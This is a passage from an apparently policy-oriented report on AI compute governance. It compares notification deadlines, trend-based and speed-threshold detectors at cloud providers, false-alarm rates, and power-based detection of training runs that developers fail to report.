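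Another Iranian site shows that a declaration is of little use if inspectors can't check it. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. Seventeen months later, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), inspectors still hadn't seen the plant and didn't know exactly where it was.

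The comparison with AI has limits. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so reporting the decision to build one gives inspectors years of notice, while a developer with idle chips might start training within days of deciding to. But a government can fine a company in its own territory, whereas the IAEA has to rely on its member states to pressure a country that refuses to cooperate.

Nuclear law still offers a useful way to combine the two kinds of deadline. Under draft UK government regulations, an operator that changes the purpose of a nuclear facility must send a preliminary design as soon as it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and the design as built later. The first deadline gives early notice, and the 200-day limit applies even if nobody can prove when the operator made its decision.

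An AI rule could require a developer to report as soon as it approves a run above the threshold, and in any case at least 14 days before training starts. In the example, the developer would have to report by 15 February even if officials never learned of its 1 February decision. If it still had not reported when the count passed 10^26 FLOP on 29 March, that alone would show a breach. The rule would need an exception for runs that grow unexpectedly, because a developer that adds chips on day 50 cannot give notice before day one. The rule could instead require that developer to report when it approves the extra chips and before the run crosses the threshold.

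## Whether trends in compute use can close the gap

A rule that relies on developers' plans works badly when a developer doesn't disclose them. However, compute providers already record how much compute each customer uses, and could use trends in those records to forecast or infer a run above the threshold. This is called trend-based detection. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a December 2023 comment to the US Commerce Department, Egan recommended monitoring use below the threshold for trends and early warning signs.

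Projecting trends in compute use can give officials weeks of notice about a customer whose use grows slowly. But the gap is smallest for these customers, and the fastest clusters can cross a threshold before they have any past use to project from.

### Dividing the remaining compute by the current speed

The simplest detector divides the compute left before the threshold by the customer's current rate of use:

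T = (C − A) ÷ R

Here C is the threshold, A is the compute the customer has used so far, R is its current speed in FLOP/s and T is the time left in seconds. The provider sends an alert once T falls below the notice period officials want.

A customer with 10,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation uses 4×10^18 FLOP/s and takes 289 days to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If officials want 60 days' notice, the provider sends the alert on day 229, at 79% of the threshold. Egan and Heim's fixed alert at 80% would arrive at almost the same time. But an alert based on the time remaining adjusts to the customer's speed. With 20,000 chips, the 60-day alert comes at 59% of the threshold, while a fixed 80% alert would give only 29 days' notice.

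The method fails on a fast cluster. Suppose a customer starts from zero on the example cluster and passes 10^25 FLOP in 2.9 days. A provider that reads its meters once a day gets its first figure after 24 hours, with less than two days left. By the third reading, the run has crossed the threshold. To give 60 days' notice, the provider would have to send the alert 57 days before the customer switched on the chips.

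At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same first reading gives 28 days' notice, compared with six days from a fixed 80% alert. But a single reading measures the cluster's speed rather than a trend, and the provider could have estimated that speed when it handed over the chips.

The division also assumes that the customer's speed stays constant. If the speed grows by a constant proportion, the time left is

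T = ln(1 + g × (C − A) ÷ R) ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate, measured in the same unit of time as R. Suppose the customer with 10,000 chips doubles its speed every 90 days. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in 152 days instead of 289. The provider can't make that forecast at the start, because it needs a few months of readings to estimate g. Customers also tend to add chips in batches, so those months may contain only one or two increases.

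A customer may also stop before it reaches the threshold. A 100-day run on 20,000 chips uses 6.9×10^25 FLOP. On day 85, the detector would forecast that the customer will pass 10^26 within 60 days, and the provider would send a false alarm even though the run had only two weeks left. The provider could avoid this error if the lease ended with the run, but not if the customer kept the chips for other work.

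How often extrapolation helps depends on how many customers are near the threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to stay far below it or exceed it from the start. They saw this as a reason to set warning levels, since a warning at 80% of the threshold would then apply mainly to customers who were going to cross it anyway. But the same pattern makes the warning less useful, because a customer who starts with a huge cluster goes from 80% to the full threshold in days. If many developers end up just below the threshold, as Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests, extrapolation will help with more customers but also produce more false alarms.

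### A detector that tests speed as well as total

Seferis and Fist designed a more elaborate detector for structuring, which means dividing an activity so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. It uses identity, configuration and network records, most of which providers already keep.

The provider first sorts each workload, or job that a customer runs, into one of three classes. It works out the job's total operations, its speed in FLOP/s and the bandwidth between its machines, and compares each figure with a limit. A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds all three limits. It counts as "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two of them, and as "non-training" if it exceeds none. A customer can't lower a job's class by declaring another purpose. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on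 a job's total operations at 10^24, because several smaller jobs may belong to one large run.

The provider then considers all the customer's "training" and "potentially training" jobs together, including those booked but not started. For every interval between the earliest start and the latest finish, software adds up consecutive jobs, adds up simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two groups. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or a combined speed exceeds the speed limit, the provider marks the customer for inspection. For example, ten consecutive jobs of 1.2×10^25 FLOP total 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

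The only intervals that need checking are those that begin and end at moments when a job starts or ends. A customer with 100 jobs has at most 200 such moments and therefore at most 19,900 intervals, which a computer can check easily.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model beneath it would take three to four years. They reason that the leading models would have moved on by then and that regulators would have had time to react. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, the limit is

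10^26 ÷ (3 × 3.16×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06×10^18 FLOP/s

or about 2,600 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation. For four years, it is about 2,000 chips.

With a limit this low, the speed test alone flags nearly every run that reaches 10^26 FLOP. A run that gets there in less than three years must exceed the speed limit at some point, and the detector flags it then, whatever its total so far. The running total matters only for slower projects.

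The example cluster runs at about 38 times the limit, so the provider would flag it on its first day of work, or earlier if the customer had booked the job in advance. No extrapolation from past use could flag it that early. The detector can because it measures capacity, and in effect it reports every cluster that could reach the threshold within three years.

### How many ordinary customers the speed limit would flag

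Renting 2,600 chips at $1.80 an hour costs about $41 million a year. Plenty of companies could spend that much on running a chatbot or scientific simulations. Any of them would exceed the speed limit, which alone is enough for the detector to flag a customer.

There seem to be no public figures on how many customers rent clusters of each size, but a provider with a million chips could have at most about 380 customers with 2,600 chips each. If half its chips went to customers above the limit, and those customers rented an average of 10,000 each, it would have 50 such customers. Officials could ask 50 companies what they were doing but would struggle to inspect them all thoroughly.

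The problem is much worse for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The three-year limit falls to about 260 chips, which cost about $4 million a year, and the same provider could have up to 3,800 customers above it. A low threshold is manageable for reports from developers because each developer knows whether it is training a large model, but a speed limit derived from that threshold also applies to customers who are not training one.

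The number of chips needed to reach the limit also depends on how the provider calculates operations. Seferis and Fist refer to a job's "theoretical" operations, which suggests that the provider would assume peak speed. In that case, a customer would reach the limit with about 1,060 chips. Regulators may also have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If they matched the three-fold annual gain that Seferis and Fist cite, the number of chips needed to reach the limit at 40% utilisation would fall from 2,600 to about 880 after a year.

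A higher speed limit would avoid flagging many of these customers. A limit based on 18 months, the longest run that Seferis and Fist expect, would allow about 5,300 chips and halve the largest possible number of flagged customers. They chose the lower limit because they would rather have some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run, and they think the burden is acceptable because few companies can finance frontier training. But the speed limit also covers companies that could never afford such training, so Seferis and Fist underestimate the number of inspections.

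### What the detector takes for granted

Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and report no test of their detector on a provider's data. They go through the ways a developer might try to avoid detection and explain why the detector should catch each one. They mention public data sets of cloud jobs but say these do not represent frontier training.

Some of their reasoning is convincing even without a test. They point out that a customer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, which never reduces the number of operations that training needs. A speed limit is therefore harder to evade than a classifier designed to recognise training by its pattern. The limit also doesn't depend on the type of model.

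The detector's institutional assumptions are less secure. They are that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body under anonymous customer identifiers. Without such reports, each provider can add up only the jobs on its own machines, so the detector could work inside one company but not across the industry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government.

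Training spread over several sites could also make detection harder, as both *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warn. Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with this. Seferis and Fist want governments to follow research on such training closely and adapt the detector when necessary.

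### Why most flags may be wrong

False alarms are as much a problem when flagging customers as when classifying jobs, because few customers are training a model above the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that several providers have 1,000 large customers between them, and ten of those customers are training such a model. The detector correctly flags 95% of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. On average, it would produce 9.5 correct flags and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. Officials would have to question about six customers for each relevant run they found.

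The share of correct flags is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of customers who are relevant, s is the proportion of those whom the detector catches, and f is the proportion of the others whom it wrongly flags. When p is 1%, reducing f helps far more than raising s. A detector that caught all ten relevant customers but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be right only 17% of the time.

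In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured how often methods for detecting AI training from electricity use raise false alarms. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested one such method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated power readings for a whole data centre. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the method caught at least 96% of the runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

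The table applies both sets of rates to the 1,000 customers. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which only 50 customers, including all ten relevant ones, have enough chips to cross the threshold, and the provider tests only those 50.

| Test | Relevant customers caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Kimpson and colleagues' rates, 96% and 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 49% |
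| 95% and 5%, on the 50 largest customers only | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |

Checking the size of the cluster first improves the result more than cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. A provider can check the size with its ordinary billing records. The speed limit may therefore be more useful as a first filter than as a reason for inspection.

The 49% in the table is too high because the method from Kimpson and colleagues detects training of any size, while only runs above the threshold are relevant. If 200 of the other 990 customers were training smaller models, the method would correctly flag about 192 of them as training, but none would be above the threshold. Fewer than 5% of the flags would then lead to a relevant run. A government needs to know whether a customer is training and whether the total compute is large enough, and a power reading doesn't distinguish one big run from several small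 ones.

Running a detector every month adds to the problem, because it has twelve chances a year to make a mistake about each customer. At a 5% error rate, if the mistakes were independent, 46% of the irrelevant customers would receive at least one flag within a year. But the same few customers would probably trigger it repeatedly, because a busy chatbot has similar patterns of use each month. The provider could record these customers' explanations and ask again only when the pattern changed.

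These error rates are acceptable for a reporting rule if a flag leads to a short question about what the customer is doing. Cutting off the customer's access on the same evidence would be unfair, since five out of six flags in the original example are wrong.

### How customers may respond to detection

A customer who knows how the detector works may change its behaviour. RAND, an American research organisation, has analysed this problem using game theory, the study of choices whose results also depend on what others do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND identified one useful signal as the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of these calculations, so a high share suggests AI work. But a model also performs them when it answers questions,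 so this signal alone would not show that a customer is training a model.

RAND's analysis also notes that customer checks don't need a compute threshold, but they do need access to specialised measurements that reveal who the user is and what they intend. A provider could then investigate a suspicious customer whose use was still far below 10^26 FLOP. However, the provider would have to judge the customer's intentions, which is much harder than adding up operations.

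Under an ordinary reporting duty, operators have more incentive to report training honestly than to hide it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways in which an operator might hide training, and only one evaded their detection method. The strongest form of this tactic concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. When the researchers tried this kind of concealment in small-scale training, they needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss.

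If that held at full scale, hiding a run that would otherwise cost $125 million would add between $116 million and $334 million. The Commerce Department's estimates for its proposed quarterly reports implied about two months of one person's work a year, so hiding a run just to avoid reporting it would make no financial sense. But the results come from simulated power readings and small training runs, so the cost of hiding a frontier run is uncertain. A developer also has much more reason to hide a run if the threshold triggers a ban or a long wait for a licence.

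Penalties can make hiding a training run unattractive even when detection is poor. If a developer faces a 10% chance of a €15 million fine, the expected cost is €1.5 million, far more than the cost of a report. The law can also make evasion itself an offence. Egan and Heim point out that American law does this for people who split up bank transactions to stay below the reporting threshold.

### Trends across the industry

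Industry-wide trends in compute use can help a government choose a threshold and decide how many staff it needs, but it can't use them to identify a particular run.

Egan and Heim expected customer checks to help the government see such trends and identify which companies were working at the frontier. The available figures were poor when they wrote. They cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough at the time for a large training run. Only a minority held AI chips, and nobody knew the exact number, which totals from providers would supply.

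Officials could use totals from compute providers to estimate the effect of a threshold before choosing it. If providers reported how many customers used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP each quarter, without naming them, officials could estimate how many more reports they would receive by lowering the threshold to 5×10^25. The estimate would be only a rough upper limit because the totals would count customers, not models.

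An agency can estimate its staffing needs from the same kind of forecast. Kumar and Manning's median implies about three new models above 10^25 FLOP a month. If each evaluation takes one team four weeks, an agency would need about three teams to test them all. It may need fewer, because some of these models would be variants of the same system and the agency could test only the most capable.

A single run is too small to detect in figures of this size. Suppose the industry has ten million H100-equivalents and adds another ten million over the next year, or about 27,000 a day. The 100,000 chips in the example cluster would account for less than four days of that growth. Officials would see the total rise as expected, whether the new chips were training one large model or serving customers.

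### Which runs a trend would reveal in time

The table compares the notice officials would get from past use with the notice they would get from an order or plan. It assumes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, daily readings and an alert when the forecast falls below 60 days. A developer that reports a plan does so 14 days before training starts. Each figure is the number of days before the run crosses the threshold.

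| Case | Notice from past use | Notice from an order or plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rented chips at constant speed | 60 days | 303 days from the plan |
| 10,000 rented chips, with 10,000 more each month | 51 days | 131 days from a full plan, or about 27 from the last order |
| 20,000 rented chips, doubled on day 50 | 46 days | 33 days from an update sent 14 days after the change |
| Example cluster, started from nothing | 28 days, and none before training | 43 days from the plan |
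| Company that moves a tenth of its million busy chips to a new run | None | 43 days from the plan |

Trend detection is most useful when a run grows after it starts. When the developer with 20,000 chips doubles its cluster on day 50, the next day's reading cuts the forecast from 94 days to 46, and the provider sends the alert that day. This is 13 days earlier than an update sent at the end of a 14-day window. A cautious provider might use the average speed over the past 30 days to avoid reacting to a brief burst of activity. Its alert would go out on day 59, still five days before the update.

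Trends also work well for the customer who adds 10,000 chips each month. None of the early orders looks large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the growing total does. The provider gets 51 days' notice instead of the 60 it wanted, because the customer adds more chips after the alert. A fixed alert at 50% of the threshold would give only 39 days.

In both cases the reporting gap was already fairly small. A faster cluster leaves a larger gap and less time for a forecast, so trend detection gives the least notice when the gap is largest.

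When a customer starts with a large cluster, only an order or a plan gives notice before training. A speed test can still flag the cluster on its first day, which is useful if the developer failed to report.

Past use is even less informative about a company that already has a large pool of chips. Suppose it has a million chips that are always busy. At 40% utilisation they perform 10^26 FLOP every 2.9 days, so a detector based only on the company's total use would constantly raise the alarm. If the company moves 100,000 chips from answering questions to training, its total use barely changes. Someone monitoring the chips' activity might notice the switch after training began, but to know beforehand they would have to know what the company had decided.

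Trends and plans don't help if a developer uses its own data centre and decides not to report. A meter on the electricity supply might at least reveal that training is happening, because Kimpson and colleagues' method needs only the whole site's power use and doesn't rely on the operator's honesty. Someone would first have to know that the site existed and have the right to install the meter.
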